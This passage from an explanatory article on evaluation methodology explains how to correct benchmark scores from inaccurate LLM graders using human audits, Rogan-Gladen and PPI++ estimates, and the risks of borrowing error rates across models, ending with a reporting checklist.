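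The paper also shows how to divide the audit between correct and wrong answers. If the grader is fairly accurate, the best ratio is approximately

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-Sp}{1-Se}}$$

For the grader in the worked example, the rule gives about 290 correct answers and 110 wrong ones out of 400, which would reduce the margin from 4.6 to 4.4 points. The gain is small, and auditors don't know which answers are correct until they have marked them, so the rule is most useful when they can use answers that people have already labeled.

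In a test on real data, language models judged which of two chatbot replies was better, and human votes served as the true preferences. The test used 10% of the votes to estimate the judges' error rates and was repeated on 100 random splits. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. The next table shows how often each method ranked all six chatbots correctly.

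| Judge | Votes used to estimate error rates | Raw marks | Corrected marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Correction helped when the raw marks had a consistent bias that changed the order of the chatbots. GPT-4.1's raw marks usually put them in the right order, so with few human labels the correction mostly added noise. With more labels, the correction did better than the raw marks. The raw marks also did worse in the last row, probably because fewer votes were left to rank the chatbots.

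Statistical correction works poorly on small benchmarks. In the earlier TroubleshootingBench example, correction would raise the strict grader's 35.8% to 40%, above the 36.4% threshold. But with only 52 questions, the 95% interval would run from about 24% to 56%, even if the grader's error rates were known exactly. Having experts mark all 52 answers would be better, because it would remove the grader's errors and leave only the uncertainty from having so few questions.

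### Error rates borrowed from another model

In the comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, published in May 2026, Fiedler also tested what happens when developers correct one model's score with another's error rates. Two language models graded the reasoning in both models' biology answers. The graders saw neither a reference answer nor the model's final choice, so they were much less accurate than answer-matching graders. The table gives J with 95% intervals.

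| Grader | J for Gemma's answers | J for Qwen's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.094 (−0.056 to 0.247) | 0.382 (0.276 to 0.494) | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 (0.027 to 0.340) | 0.528 (0.415 to 0.639) | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |

Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the grader, the estimates of its lead were:

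| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw marks | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate audits | +14.2 points | +9.0 to +19.5 |

Correcting Gemma's score with error rates measured on Qwen's answers made it much less accurate, and the interval did not reveal the problem. The grader, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. On Qwen's answers, its specificity was 0.395 and its J was 0.382. Gemma's raw score was 0.699, so its corrected score was (0.699 + 0.395 − 1)/0.382, or about 0.25, while its true accuracy was 0.766. Qwen's rates imply that the grader almost never rejects a correct answer, so the correction treated Gemma's wrongly rejected answers as Gemma's own errors.

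Using separate error rates removed this bias but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the lead right, but its interval also excluded the true lead. When J is this close to 0, Fiedler advises doubting every estimate instead of choosing the most favorable one.

If developers correct model A's score with error rates measured on model B, the bias in a large audit is

$$\frac{\theta_A(Se_A-Se_B) - (1-\theta_A)(Sp_A-Sp_B)}{J_B}$$

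Fiedler therefore proposes two checks before trusting a correction. J should be large enough for each model, and the difference in J between models should be close to 0, with an interval that includes 0. Both checks require some human labels for every model, so reusing an audit saves less work than it appears to.

Borrowed error rates can pass the second check and still give a wrong result. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included 0, but the borrowed rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind (3.0 to 15.6) when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. Error rates can also differ between two models when J is the same. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 on model A, and 0.90 for both on model B. J is 0.80 for each model, but using B's rates would understate A's accuracy by 6 points. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would reveal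 the difference. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the interval for the difference in Mistral Large's sensitivity excluded 0.

The gap between two models' raw scores can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large scored Gemma at 72% and Qwen at 70%, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. Gemma's raw lead of 2.5 points was close to its true lead of 2.6 because the two large errors nearly cancelled.

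### What correction cannot repair

Correction moves a score toward the human marks, so it reproduces any mistakes in them. The corrected score also depends on how the human markers define "correct". On Feng and colleagues' 998 answers, correcting the same grader's score would give about 50% with the reference-based labels and about 64% with the fact-based ones. Both estimates could have narrow intervals, because the intervals don't include uncertainty about which definition to use.

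An audit also can't show how a grader treats a model that wasn't in it. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction separately to each condition in an experiment and found that 48 audited cases per condition were too few for a precise result. More cases would have narrowed the intervals, but the correction would still have assumed that the grader's error rates were the same on the audited cases as on the cases being scored.

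### What a corrected score should report

Fiedler's reporting checklist covers most of what readers need to judge a correction. With a few additions, a report should give:

- the raw score, the corrected score and the correction method
- the definition of a correct answer, and how people marked the audit and settled disagreements
- the four audit counts for each model and any sampling weights, along with sensitivity, specificity and J and their intervals
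- the model whose answers supplied the error rates, and, if it isn't the model being scored, evidence that the rates carry over
- an interval that includes uncertainty from both the benchmark questions and the audit
- for a comparison, an interval for the difference between the models, calculated by resampling questions so that both models' answers to a question stay together

If the audit includes several answers to the same question, the intervals for the error rates should also treat those answers as a group, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends. Otherwise, one faulty reference answer could count as several independent grading errors.

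The headline result for the worked example would be a raw score of 49.2% and a corrected score of 60% (95% interval 55% to 65%), based on 400 audited answers from the same model.
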